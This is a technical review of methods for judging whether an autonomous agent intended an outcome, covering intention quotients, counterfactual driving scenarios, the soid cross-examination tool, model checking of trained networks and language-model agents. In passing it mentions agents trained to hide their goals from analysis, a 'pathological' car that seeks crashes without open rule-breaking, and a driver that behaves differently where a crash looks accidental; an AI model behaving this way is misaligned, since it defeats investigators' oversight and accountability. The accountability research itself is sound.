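The last step holds because P_max − P_π and P_π − P_min add up to σ. At Far, B avoids a crash with probability 0.70, where the minimum possible is 0.10 and the maximum is 0.94. Its quotient for avoiding a crash is therefore 0.60 / 0.84 = 0.714, which is 1 minus its quotient for crashing, 0.286. The result also holds for traces, because these differences add up to the scope in every state. B's quotient for avoiding a crash along the trace is 0.833.

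The published thresholds are symmetric (0.25 = 1 − 0.75), so every agent whose behaviour towards the collision is "non-intentional" also shows evidence of intentionally avoiding it. This is a stronger meaning than the word "non-intentional" suggests. A driver who has no wish to hit anybody but pays no attention to pedestrians is not trying to avoid them, and may well score too high to be classed as non-intentional. An investigator who wanted a weaker meaning could raise the lower threshold to, say, 0.4, so that an agent could be classed as non-intentional without showing evidence of intentional avoidance.

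### Commitment along a trace

An average doesn't depend on the order of the states, but Cohen and Levesque's conditions for dropping a goal do. Cano Córdoba adds a definition of commitment that applies their idea to a trace s₁, …, sₙ.

The definition has two thresholds. δ_I is a high value for the quotient, and δ_B is a probability close to 0. The agent is committed to the event if there is some position k in the trace such that every state sᵢ from k to the end meets this condition:

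if P_max(sᵢ) > δ_B and P_min(sᵢ) < 1 − δ_B, then ρ(sᵢ) ≥ δ_I.

A state is *open* if it meets both conditions in the "if" part, meaning that the event is still possible but not almost certain. From position k onwards, a committed agent must have a high quotient in every open state. The definition places no requirement on the agent in other states, where success is either almost certain or no longer a real possibility. The two probabilities stand in for the agent's beliefs about success, although a badly trained agent's beliefs may differ from the investigator's model.

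As printed, the definition is flawed because any agent satisfies it on a trace that ends in the target event, as the thesis's reference traces do. In the last state of such a trace, P_min is 1, which is not less than 1 − δ_B, so the state is not open. The "if … then" condition then holds automatically, because its "if" part is false. Choosing k = n leaves only this state to check, so the definition is satisfied whatever the agent did. For example, D brakes at every opportunity, yet along Far, Near, Crash it is as committed to crashing as A is under the definition. Setting δ_B to 0, which Cano Córdoba says makes the definition stricter, doesn't help, because 1 is not less than 1 either. The definition is also satisfied automatically on a trace that ends in Safe, where P_max is 0.

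The smallest fix is to require at least one open state from k onwards. With δ_I at 0.75 and δ_B at 0.05, Far and Near are open and Crash is not. Under this requirement, B and D fail because their quotient in Near is 0. A passes, and C also passes if k is the position of Near.

C's result shows another weakness. Under this repair, an agent is committed exactly when its quotient is high in the *last* open state. If that quotient is high, k can be the position of that state. If it is low, no choice of k works, because every choice that includes an open state also includes the last one. The test therefore depends only on that state, which is hardly what commitment means. C brakes in Far, so it seems wrong to call it committed to a crash because of one later action.

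A better repair would require the open states from k onwards to contain at least half of the trace's total scope. Near has 0.60 out of 1.44, or 42%, so C would have to start from Far, where it would fail with a quotient of 0.143. Only A would pass. One half is as arbitrary as the other thresholds, but it requires an agent to keep to its course for a substantial part of the time when its choices mattered.

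The definition also needs a minimum scope for open states. If the brakes have failed and every policy gives a 0.5 chance of a crash, the state is open but the scope is zero, so the quotient is undefined and the condition is neither true nor false. None of these faults affects the published verdicts on the cars, which use only the scope and the quotient.

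## Adding counterfactual scenarios when the evidence is weak

On a slippery road, a driver who wants to hit a pedestrian and one who wants to avoid them may have almost the same chance of a crash, so the record of events can't distinguish the two. Cano Córdoba and colleagues propose placing the same events in slightly different circumstances, such as a dry road, and scoring the driver again.

The investigator first scores the reference trace and stops if the thresholds already give a verdict. Otherwise, the investigator generates a batch of N altered traces, adds them to the reference trace to form a set T, averages the scope and the quotient over T, and applies the same thresholds to the averages. The investigator repeats this with further batches, each added to T, until there is a verdict or the number of scenarios reaches a limit the investigator chose.

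The hand model can represent the dry road. On a wet road, suppose braking in Far leads to Safe with probability only 0.3, and braking in Near leads to a crash with probability 0.8 instead of 0.3. Accelerating in Near still leads to a crash with probability 0.9. The scope is then 0.9 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34 at Far and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 at Near, an average of 0.22. If the crash happened on the wet road, even driver A, who coasts and then accelerates, gets "not enough evidence".

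Now the investigator adds two dry-road scenarios, one with a parked truck and one without. The truck makes no difference in a model this small. Each scenario has a scope of 0.72, so the average over the three traces is 0.55. A's quotient is 1 in all three, and the verdict becomes "intentional".

Cano Córdoba describes the quotient of T as the average over its traces but does not state whether to weight them by scope. The choice changes the result for driver B, who coasts and then brakes. B's quotient is 0.545 on the wet road and 0.167 in each dry scenario. A plain average gives 0.29, which is "not enough evidence", while a weighted average gives 0.22, which is "non-intentional". Weighting is the better reading because it follows the rule for states within a trace.

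The loop suits a shortage of scope better than a middling quotient such as driver C's 0.5, which more dry-road scenarios would only reproduce.

### Three ways to generate scenarios

The first method relies on a human expert to ask the kind of questions used in accident inquiries. For the crosswalk collision, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest three: what if the car had driven more slowly, what if the pedestrian had been visible earlier, and what if the road conditions had been different? Someone then has to translate each question into a trace that the model allows. This takes a lot of expert time, and the answers depend on which questions the expert thinks of.

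The second method needs an expert only once, to sort the state variables into two groups. In the thesis, integral variables describe the course of events, such as positions and speeds, and peripheral variables describe circumstances that stay the same throughout, such as how slippery the road is. A program then copies the reference trace, leaves every integral value unchanged, and gives the peripheral variables new values within a distance ε of the old ones. It keeps the copy if the trace is still valid and still ends in the target event.

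The formula contains a small error. It requires each new value to differ from the old one by strictly less than ε, but both texts recommend setting ε to 0 for any variable that should not change. No difference can be less than 0, so the formula would then allow no scenarios. Changing "less than ε" to "at most ε" fixes this.

The 2023 paper and the thesis use the same labels in opposite ways. In the 2023 paper, the investigator varies "integral" variables and leaves "peripheral" ones unchanged. The thesis reverses this, as Cano Córdoba notes in a footnote. The reversal changes the method as well as the names, because both texts call the car's speed "integral". The investigator would therefore vary speed under the 2023 wording but not under the thesis's. The 2023 wording can't work for speed, because the paper's formula gives each varied quantity one value for the whole trace, while a car's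 speed changes from state to state. The thesis avoids this problem by varying only what stays constant during the events.

The third method accepts any valid trace whose states all lie within a distance η of the corresponding states in the reference trace, under a given distance measure. It doesn't require sorting the variables, so the car's positions and speeds may change too. As printed, the requirement to end in the target event applies to the *reference* trace, which always meets it, so this is presumably another slip.

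If nobody has defined a distance, the investigator can derive one from the model. Such "bisimulation" distances treat two states as close when the same actions lead to similar results with similar probabilities. Cano Córdoba warns that they take a lot of computation and that users will find it hard to see why two states count as close. They may also fail to produce scenarios with more scope. If the same actions have nearly the same results in two states, the highest and lowest chances of a collision should be nearly the same in both. Most neighbours of a reference trace with too little scope would then also have too little.

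### The driving experiment

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested the second method on the crosswalk collision. They had written the trace by hand and programmed the driver to hit the pedestrian when it could, so they knew the right answer beforehand.

The program varied five quantities:

| Quantity | Value in the reference trace | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the slippery stretch | 20 m | 10 to 30 m |
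| End of the slippery stretch | 45 m | 35 to 55 m |
| Slipperiness factor (1 = not slippery) | 2.5 | 1 to 4 |
| Pedestrian's hesitancy factor (1 = ignores the car) | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Truck blocks the view | yes | yes or no |

The reference trace, with a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of 0.18, had given no verdict. The program then added scenarios in batches of five, and both texts report that it drew the values uniformly from these ranges. The results are averages over five runs, with the standard deviation between runs after the ± sign:

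| Traces in T | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.78 ± 0.03 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 53 ± 16 |
| 11 | 0.81 ± 0.02 | 0.44 ± 0.03 | 147 ± 42 |
| 16 | 0.83 ± 0.02 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 227 ± 32 |
| 21 | 0.84 ± 0.01 | 0.50 ± 0.01 | 318 ± 64 |

With 21 traces, the averages passed both thresholds and the verdict was "intentional", which matches the program. The average scope passed only narrowly, at 0.50 with a spread of 0.01, which suggests that some of the five runs were still just short of the minimum.

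The driver's quotient was above 0.75 from the first batch onwards, so the remaining 15 scenarios were needed only to raise the scope. Scope depends on the model and the comparison policies, not on the driver's behaviour. Clearing a driver with a quotient near 0 would have taken about as many scenarios, so the number of scenarios doesn't show how strong the case against a driver is.

### The kind of counterfactual involved

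On their poster, Cano Córdoba and colleagues distinguish between what the agent could have done differently, which they assess by model checking with P_max and P_min, and how it would have behaved in a different situation, which they assess with the altered scenarios.

The second question needs care because the altered trace does not show what the agent would have done. It keeps the car and the pedestrian in the same positions at every state and changes the condition of the road. A trace is valid as long as some action makes each step possible, so the suspect's own policy might never have produced this one on a dry road. This is less unfair than it sounds, because the score at each state is based on what the suspect's own policy would do from there. A driver who would have braked and left the collision course gets credit for it at every state before the braking.

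The requirement that altered traces still end in the target event excluded none of them in the experiment. The collision condition depends only on positions, which the method doesn't change, so every altered trace ended in a collision. It is also hard to see what the requirement adds in general, since the agent has no scope of agency in the final state, and a near miss on a dry road can reveal as much about a driver as a collision.

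Counterfactuals in causal models instead keep the circumstances fixed and change the action. *Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* presents a logic for reasoning about such counterfactuals. Given an observed path, an investigator can use it to compute what would have happened under a different policy with the same random factors.

To see the difference in the hand model, suppose driver A accelerated in Near on the dry road and crashed. Let u be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, representing the luck of that moment. Accelerating leads to a crash if u is below 0.9, and braking does if u is below 0.3. Since A crashed, u must have been below 0.9, so the chance that braking would also have ended in a crash is 0.3 / 0.9, or one in three.

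The MDP alone doesn't determine this answer. If braking led to a crash when u was *above* 0.7, its crash probability would still be 0.3, but the answer would be 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22. An investigator therefore has to add assumptions about how the chance factors behind one action's outcome would have affected the other's. P_max and P_min need no such assumptions, because they are forward-looking probabilities under other policies and don't depend on which chance events actually occurred.

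The causal question is whether the acceleration changed what happened to the pedestrian. The altered scenarios test what the driver's choices depended on, which is closer to intention. A court would want to know both, and Cano Córdoba notes that causation is necessary for legal responsibility.

### Which scenarios to add and when to stop

The published averages don't fit the description of how the program chose the scenarios. Each average includes the reference trace and all earlier batches, so subtracting their contribution gives the average scope of the traces in each new batch. For the first batch, this is (6 × 0.33 − 0.18) / 5 = 0.36.

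| Batch | Mean scope of this batch | Mean scope of all added traces so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Under uniform sampling, every batch should have about the same scope. Here the first batch's scope is far below the others, which are close to one another. Rounding in the published figures is unlikely to explain the gap, because it could shift the second batch's value by about 0.02 at most. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because each value averages 25 traces (five in each of five runs) and the first-batch averages varied little between runs.

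A longer run with another driver in the same scenario supports the same conclusion. It reached 100 traces and ended with a scope of 0.64, so the added traces averaged about 0.65. Scope doesn't depend on the driver, so this should be close to the true average for the published ranges. At that rate, the first batch of five would have raised the average to (0.18 + 5 × 0.65) / 6 = 0.57, and the loop would have stopped at six traces instead of 21.

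So uniform sampling, as described, doesn't explain the results. A program would produce this pattern if it began near the reference values and then widened its search, or if it favoured high-scope traces from the second batch on. Both texts remark that "emphasis can be put on" such traces. Checking the sampling code in the repository named in the 2023 paper should settle the question. The verdict doesn't depend on the answer, because the driver's quotient was high at every stage.

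High-scope traces are the informative ones, and because scope doesn't depend on the suspect's policy, favouring them isn't the same as choosing scenarios in which the suspect looks guilty. But the minimum scope was supposed to measure how much confidence the evidence deserves, and an investigator who picks traces for their scope can meet that minimum at will. For example, adding one trace with a scope of 0.90 to the published reference trace raises the average to 0.54.

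High-scope scenarios also differ systematically from low-scope ones. Cano Córdoba reports that scope is generally highest when the road is not very slippery, there is no truck and the pedestrian pays little attention to the car. A driver may behave differently in those conditions, and a malicious one has a reason to. For example, a driver could copy A on wet roads, where a crash will look like an accident, and the careful driver D on dry ones. In the earlier example with one wet and two dry scenarios, this driver's weighted quotient is 0.44 / 3.32 = 0.13, which gives a verdict of "non-intentional" even though the driver did everything possible to cause the crash on the wet road, where it happened. An investigator can guard against this by reporting the quotient separately for each kind of circumstance before averaging.

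Stopping as soon as the averages cross a threshold creates another bias. Suppose a driver's quotient is 1 in half of all possible scenarios and 0.4 in the other half, with the same ample scope in each. The true average is 0.70, below the 0.75 needed for "intentional". Leaving the reference trace aside, an investigator who decides in advance to use 15 scenarios will wrongly reach that verdict about 30% of the time. One who checks after every five scenarios and stops at the first verdict will wrongly reach it about 59% of the time by the fifteenth. Each check is another chance for a run of high quotients to produce the verdict, and stopping there prevents later scenarios from correcting it.

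This has little effect on the published verdict, because its quotient never fell below the threshold after the first batch, but it could matter more in a closer case. The simplest solution is to fix the number of scenarios beforehand, which wouldn't take long. The later batches took about 18 seconds per trace, so 100 traces would take about half an hour.

Better still, the investigator could choose a few values for each quantity and test every combination instead of sampling. Sampling is needed only when there are too many combinations to test. Here, three values for each of the four numerical quantities, with and without the truck, make 3⁴ × 2 = 162 scenarios, which would take about 50 minutes to compute. Neither side could then object to which scenarios the program happened to draw, though they could still argue about the ranges.

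### Questioning the program directly

Several of the same researchers developed a method that needs no MDP. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) treats the investigation as a cross-examination, in which a human asks questions and a program derives the answers from the agent's code. *soid* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues) presents their tool, also called soid, as an aid to legal accountability that returns proven answers about what an agent did or would have done.

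The investigator starts from the car's logs and writes the situation as a list of equations, such as "the other car's position is 1.376" and "its signal is right". Changing a value gives one counterfactual scenario, and replacing it with a range, such as 1.0 to 1.5, gives many.

The tool then uses symbolic execution, which runs the decision code with symbols in place of the changed inputs and records the conditions under which the code takes each path. It passes these conditions to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. For a "might" question, the solver looks for a situation in the family where the car makes the decision. For a "would" question, it checks whether the car makes the decision in every situation in the family, and produces a counterexample if it doesn't.

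In an example from Judson and colleagues, a self-driving car without the right of way enters a junction because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight and they collide. The self-driving car may have been reasonable, or impatient and indifferent to the risk, or "pathological", meaning that it looks for chances to cause crashes without blatantly breaking traffic law. A verbal explanation from the car wouldn't settle which, because the reasonable car and the pathological one could both truthfully report that going straight would probably not cause a crash and would bring them nearer their goal.

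Two questions separate the three:

| Car | Might a different signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car wasn't signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | Yes | No |
| Impatient | No | No |
| Pathological | No | Yes |

Waiting in the second situation suggests that the car was baiting the other driver into crossing in front of it.

These counterfactuals follow different rules from the altered driving traces. The history must match the facts up to a moment the investigator chooses. The investigator may then change the situation freely, even to one the real history could not have led to. From then on, the outside world stays fixed while the program decides. Judson and colleagues therefore need no model of the road or the pedestrian, which removes the hardest part of building the MDP. They also examine the whole program as it runs, including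 faults in how it prepares its inputs, whereas an MDP policy is a simplified copy of the program.

The investigator needs the code, and proofs take much more computing than tests. The loop doesn't sample within a family of situations, so chance in sampling can't affect the answer. The choice of questions can still affect it. The loop has no thresholds, and the investigator alone decides when to stop asking questions.

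The soid tool also doesn't model probabilities. With the environment held fixed, it can establish that the car would have accelerated towards the pedestrian at every speed from 3 to 5 m/s, but it can't determine whether accelerating raised the chance of a collision from 0.50 to 0.51 or from 0.06 to 0.90. An investigator still needs the MDP for that, and the MDP is hard to build.

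## Applying the measures to trained neural-network agents

Cano Córdoba and colleagues wrote their drivers by hand, so their results don't show whether the measures work on an agent that learned its behaviour. Both the 2023 paper and the thesis leave reinforcement-learning agents in demanding settings to future work. According to both, an investigator would first need an efficient way to translate a neural network into a policy on the MDP, at least for the states that matter.

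### Querying the network in every state

If the MDP has no more than about a million states, a program can run the network on each of them. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that does this by connecting reinforcement-learning software to the probabilistic model checker Storm. The tool feeds an initial state to the network and reads off the action. It adds only the states to which that action can lead, then repeats this for each new state until there are none left. The result is a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices, and Storm computes P_π from it. The tool uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture doesn't matter.

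*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that Storm can also find optimal policies for an MDP. The same program can therefore compute P_max and P_min.

One of the tool's test cases is small enough to work out both measures for a real trained network. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee in the far corner. The cells run from 0 to 15, row by row, with holes at 5, 7, 11 and 12. The agent moves in the intended direction one time in three and otherwise slips to one side. Gross and colleagues trained a network for 100,000 episodes, with a reward only for reaching the frisbee. They report its chance of falling into the water from the start (0.18) and its chance of reaching the frisbee from cell 10 (0.76). Solving the equations for the extremes gives the rest:

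| Event | Starting cell | P_π | P_min | P_max | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the frisbee | 10 | 0.76 | 0 | 13/17 = 0.76 | 0.76 | 1 |
| Falling into the water | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

The network therefore shows evidence of aiming at the frisbee, which its developers rewarded, and not at the water. This is only a basic check, since the task is easy and the network learned it almost perfectly.

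The quotient for the water depends on the comparison policies. P_min is 0 because an agent that always tries to move up from the start slides along the top row forever, without falling in the water or reaching the frisbee. If the investigator excludes policies that can wander forever, P_min rises to 3/17 (about 0.18) and the network's quotient falls to about 0.

The method becomes slow as models grow:

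| Environment | States in the MDP | States in the policy's chain | Time to build the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 14 | 0.25 seconds |
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 5 seconds |
| James Bond (Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 33 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 52 minutes |
| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 110 minutes, then the check failed |

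At these rates, a chain covering all of the traffic model's roughly 120,000 states would take about 4 to 40 minutes to build on the same laptop. The 10 × 10 case also shows that P_π can be easier to compute than the extremes. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP, which has 119 million transitions, but could handle the policy's chain, which has 29 million.

Investigators need to change this procedure because the tool builds the chain from a single initial state, and an altered trace may pass through states that the agent would never reach from there. They can add an artificial first state that leads to every state in the traces, so that the chain contains all of them.

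### Rounding, randomness and memory

A network trained on continuous readings may act differently in states that the traffic model's grid combines into one. For example, it might coast at 1.6 m/s and brake at 2.4 m/s, but the grid rounds both speeds to 2 m/s.

When several values count as one, COOL-MC can keep every action that the network chooses for any of them, and Storm then computes the highest and lowest P_π that those actions allow. For continuous readings, the investigator would have to sample values within each interval. Suppose a driver in the hand model always brakes in Near but brakes at some speeds and coasts at others in Far. Its P_π at Far lies between 0.06 and 0.30, and its quotient lies between 0 and 0.286. If the range for the quotient is too wide to support a verdict, the grid is too coarse for that network.

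Many trained networks output a probability for each action and then pick one at random. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) defines such a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions. The chance of moving from s to s′ is then the average over the actions:

Σ π(a|s) × T(s, a, s′)

Cano Córdoba notes that if the action probabilities are unknown, the investigator has to estimate them by sampling the agent's decisions many times. With access to the network, the investigator can read them from its output instead.

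The quotient also depends on how the manufacturer ran the network. Developers often let an agent sample its actions from the network's probabilities during training but have it always take the most probable action afterwards. Suppose a network gives braking in Near a probability of 0.6 and accelerating 0.4. If the car samples its actions, its chance of a crash from Near is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.54, and its quotient there is 0.4. If it always takes the most probable action, it brakes, and its quotient is 0.

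Memory is harder to handle because it multiplies the number of states. A driver that remembers only which of the three actions it took last would turn 120,000 states into as many as 360,000, which is still manageable. But a recurrent network carries a list of numbers from one step to the next. Even 64 numbers with two possible values each would have about 18 quintillion combinations. Few of these would arise in practice, but a program can't determine in advance which ones, so simulation soon becomes the only practical method.

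If the manufacturer won't share the network, the investigator has only the agent's recorded behaviour. Cano Córdoba suggests two ways to reconstruct the agent's policy from these records. Imitation learning trains a copy to act as the agent did, while inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains the agent's choices. He warns that the reconstruction must be accurate before investigators use it to hold anyone accountable, and that researchers have already trained agents to hide their goals from this kind of analysis.

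Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent was maximising some reward, which comes close to assuming what the investigator wants to find out. Imitation avoids that assumption, but a copy is least reliable in the situations with the fewest records. Driver C seldom reaches Near, so a copy trained on its ordinary journeys would have few examples of the one action that distinguishes C from the careful driver D.

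### Estimating the agent's probability from simulated runs

For a model too large to check exactly, the investigator can estimate P_π by repeatedly starting a simulator in a state from the trace, letting the agent act, and counting how often it reaches the event. If the network has memory, the investigator also has to restore its contents. Each run needs a time limit, and if the limit is short, counting unfinished runs as safe will make the estimate too low.

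Hoeffding's inequality gives a number of runs, n, that is enough for the estimate to fall within ε of the true probability, except with a probability of at most δ:

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

By Hoeffding's inequality, 738 runs (ln(40) / 0.005, rounded up) are enough to estimate a probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, whatever the true probability is.

The error in the quotient is larger, because the formula divides by the scope. The published reference trace, for example, has a scope of 0.18 and a quotient of 0.73. If it has six states, the investigator could make 123 runs from each, or 738 in total, to estimate the average P_π over the trace to within 0.05. Even if P_max and P_min are known exactly, the quotient is then accurate only to within 0.05 / 0.18 = 0.28, so the true quotient could be anywhere from 0.45 to 1.

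Narrowing this to ±0.05 would take 22,771 runs. With a scope of 0.84, as at Far in the hand model, 1,046 would be enough. The number of runs grows with the inverse square of the scope, so the traces that provide the least evidence about the agent need the most runs. This is another reason to add counterfactual scenarios with more scope.

Hoeffding's inequality is too pessimistic for rare harms. If the true chance of a crash is 0.01, the usual standard error for a proportion gives a margin of about ±0.007 after 738 runs. If the chance of a crash on that road can range from 0.001 to 0.10, this margin produces an error of about 0.07 in the quotient, compared with 0.5 from Hoeffding's inequality.

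### Training other agents to estimate the extremes

Simulating the suspect gives only P_π. The investigator can estimate P_max and P_min by training two more agents, one rewarded for reaching the event and the other for avoiding it. If the reward is 1 for entering the event and 0 otherwise, with no discount for delay, an agent's expected reward is its probability of reaching the event. The investigator then simulates both agents from the states in the trace.

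Training rarely finds the best possible policy. As long as both agents belong to the comparison set, the harmful one can't exceed P_max and will usually fall short of it, while the careful one will usually stay above P_min. The estimated scope is therefore too small, apart from sampling error. In *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of maintenance for a network of three bridges, the trained agent violated the safety requirement with a probability of 3.5%, although the theoretical minimum was 0%. An error of 0.035 would be almost a fifth of the published trace's scope. However, the model's probabilities were artificial, and an agent trained purely for safety might have come closer to the minimum.

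The effect on the quotient is less predictable. At Far in the hand model, the true extremes are 0.06 and 0.90. Suppose that the careful agent manages only 0.12 and the harmful one only 0.70, so that the estimated scope is 0.58 instead of 0.84:

| Driver | P_π at Far | True quotient | Estimated quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 1 | 1.34 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.286 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.18 | 0.143 | 0.10 |
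| D | 0.06 | 0 | −0.10 |

If the harmful agent is badly trained, every driver's quotient rises except that of a driver at the very bottom of the scale, which would help the injured pedestrian's lawyer. The manufacturer would gain from a badly trained careful agent, which lowers every driver's quotient except that of a driver at the very top.

Quotients outside the range from 0 to 1 at least show that the training fell short. The investigator can bring them back into range by including the suspect's policy among those that set the extremes, as Cano Córdoba's definition requires. Driver A would then get exactly 1, but only because nobody had trained a more dangerous driver. It is better to train several agents of each kind and use the highest and lowest probabilities found in each state. The investigator could also train agents in the same way on a smaller model, where the exact extremes are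 available, to see how far the agents fall short of them.

Sampling also adds error. If each of the three probabilities comes from 738 runs, the scope alone could be off by 0.10, which is more than half of 0.18.

### Policy graphs built from observed behaviour

Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024), in *Intention-aware policy graphs*, estimate intentions without access to the network, its reward function or a ready-made MDP. Their method works as follows:

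1. Record the agent's actions and surroundings over many episodes.
2. Reduce each situation to a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding. Situations with the same facts count as one state.
3. Count how often each action and each next state follow each state. These frequencies form the policy graph.
4. Propose a desire, defined as a set of states and an action that would fulfil the desire there.
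5. Calculate for every state the probability that the agent will go on to fulfil the desire. The program starts from the states where the action would fulfil it and works backwards, ignoring contributions below about 0.0001.
6. Attribute an intention to the agent wherever this probability reaches a "commitment threshold", such as 0.5.

In the hand model, the desire might be to accelerate towards the pedestrian, which is possible only in Near. Driver C fulfils this desire with probability 1 in Near and 0.2 in Far. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributes the intention to C in Near but not in Far.

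The method was tested on Overcooked, a game in which two agents share a kitchen, put onions in pots and deliver soup. The agents included networks trained by reinforcement learning, an agent trained to imitate human players, and one that acted at random. Each graph came from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. The proposed desires were to start a soup, to add an onion to a pot that already had one, and to deliver soup.

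The best result came from a kitchen where a counter separates the agents. With a threshold of 0.5, the method attributed an intention to one trained agent 77% of the time, with an average fulfilment probability of 91%. In another kitchen, it attributed intentions only about 15% of the time to the agents that specialised in delivery.

The 91% is less impressive than it looks because it averages the graph's own probabilities over only those states where they reach the threshold, so it could never have been below 50%. The agent that acted at random also scored well on this measure, because in a few states random actions were likely to fulfil a desire eventually. It differed from the other agents in how seldom the method attributed an intention to it, which in one kitchen was less than 0.1% of the time.

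A separate test shows how much the choice of facts matters. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues turned each graph back into a policy and ran it in the game. For one agent, a graph that left out the partner's position apparently produced a policy that scored zero, while the original agent averaged 108 points. Adding the partner's direction brought the score to within a point of the original. An investigator could run the same check on any reconstructed policy, though equal scores don't guarantee the same behaviour.

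The probability in step 5 is an estimate of P_π, with fulfilment of the desire as the event. The method compares it with a fixed threshold instead of with P_max and P_min, so it can't separate what the agent did from what the situation allowed. For example, driver D on the wet road brakes in Near, as a careful driver should, but still crashes with probability 0.8. If entering Crash is the proposed desire, a threshold of 0.5 would attribute to D an intention to crash, although D's quotient is 0. The method can also miss an intention to crash. On a road where even the most dangerous policy causes a crash only one time in ten, no driver would reach the threshold.

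P_max and P_min are hard to estimate from the graph because it records only what followed the actions the agent took. If the agent always takes the same action in a given state, the data contain only one policy, and the estimates of P_max, P_min and P_π are all equal. Records from other agents in the same environment would help if those agents reached the relevant states.

A counterfactual scenario can put a trained agent in conditions that its training didn't cover. Late in one recorded game, an agent holding soup next to the delivery point found an onion on the counter, a combination that appeared nowhere in its graph. Instead of delivering the soup, it kept turning and trying to interact with the onion. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest that it had never met this situation in training. A driver trained only on wet roads might act strangely too in a dry-road scenario, and a high quotient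 there could result from the unfamiliar conditions instead of an aim. The investigator should therefore check which conditions the training covered before choosing the scenarios' ranges.

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a large language model can also serve as a policy if its task is small and well defined. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extended COOL-MC to such agents. For each state, their program sends the model a prompt describing the situation and converts the answer into an action. It then builds the Markov chain as before. In Frozen Lake and similar tasks, the open models they tested, which run on a single computer, generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning.

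The resulting policy is a property of the prompt, model and conversion program together. For example, if the model's answer doesn't match any permitted action, the program may substitute a default one, and the agent's score will then partly reflect that choice. Gross and colleagues also fix the random seed, so that the same prompt always gets the same answer. If a model would otherwise choose a dangerous action three times in ten, with a fixed seed it will choose that action either every time or never. An investigator would need to repeat each prompt with many seeds to estimate the real proportion.

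The method requires a complete MDP, a finite list of actions and an agent without memory. An agent that works on an ordinary computer with internet access meets none of these requirements. It can type any command, the results depend on software and people that no one has modelled, and each decision may depend on everything the agent has read and written so far.

The closest substitute is simulation. An investigator could save a copy of the computer and the agent's full transcript from just before the suspicious action, then restart the agent from that point many times and count how often it causes the event. To estimate the highest and lowest probabilities of the event, the investigator could restart the same model with instructions to cause or avoid it. These instructed agents would have the same weakness as trained ones. If the model often refuses to cause harm, the estimate of P_max will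 be too low and the suspect's quotient too high.

The runs would also take a lot of computing time. If each takes an hour, 738 runs for each of the three agents would take 2,214 hours for a single starting point, although many could run at once. The saved copy wouldn't include the outside servers the agent had contacted, so the investigator would have to build imitations, which the agent might treat differently from the real servers.

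## Comparing several agents in the same scenario

The driver programmed to hit the pedestrian was one of three that Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested at the crosswalk. The 2023 paper doesn't explain how the other two worked, but Cano Córdoba does in the thesis. One is reckless and ignores the pedestrian's position completely, and the other is cautious. All three started from the same reference trace and went through the same loop of added scenarios, with the same thresholds:

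| Driver | Traces used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic (hits the pedestrian if it can) | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Intentional |
| Reckless | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Non-intentional |

The loop for the reckless driver stopped at its limit of 100 traces. The average scope had probably passed 0.5 after 20 or 30 traces, as it did for the other two agents. The remaining 70 or so only confirmed a quotient near 0.53, almost midway between the thresholds, and another hundred would probably have done the same.

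### Why the original trace couldn't separate the drivers

The reference trace has an average scope of 0.18, so the chances of a collision under any two comparison policies differ by at most 18 percentage points on average. The three drivers' collision chances must all fall within that range. Model checking can still calculate a different quotient for each driver, but with so little scope, a small error in the model could account for the differences. In the hand model, for example, A's and D's chances of a crash from Near differ by only 0.10 on the wet road, but by 0.60 on the dry one.

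Cano Córdoba and colleagues plotted the three drivers' collision probabilities along the reference trace and along one altered trace with a high scope. They concluded that a single altered trace can distinguish policies that seemed impossible to tell apart with any confidence in the original events. This works because the drivers' policies already differed, but the slippery road and the truck kept those differences from having much effect on the outcome.

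### What the experiment validates

The scores match how the drivers were designed. The driver built to hit the pedestrian has the highest quotient, the one that ignores the pedestrian is in between, and the cautious one has the lowest. A method that failed this check would be worthless, but the check covers only three drivers in one scenario, and the same people designed both the drivers and the measures.

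The result for the reckless driver is harder to interpret than the other two. Both texts describe it as showing evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian "in a lower magnitude", and whether that is enough depends on the thresholds. But the designers gave this driver no interest in the pedestrian. An investigator who lowered the upper threshold to 0.5 would find that it had acted intentionally, which would be wrong by the designers' own account. So the experiment supports the measures much better at the two ends of the scale than in the middle.

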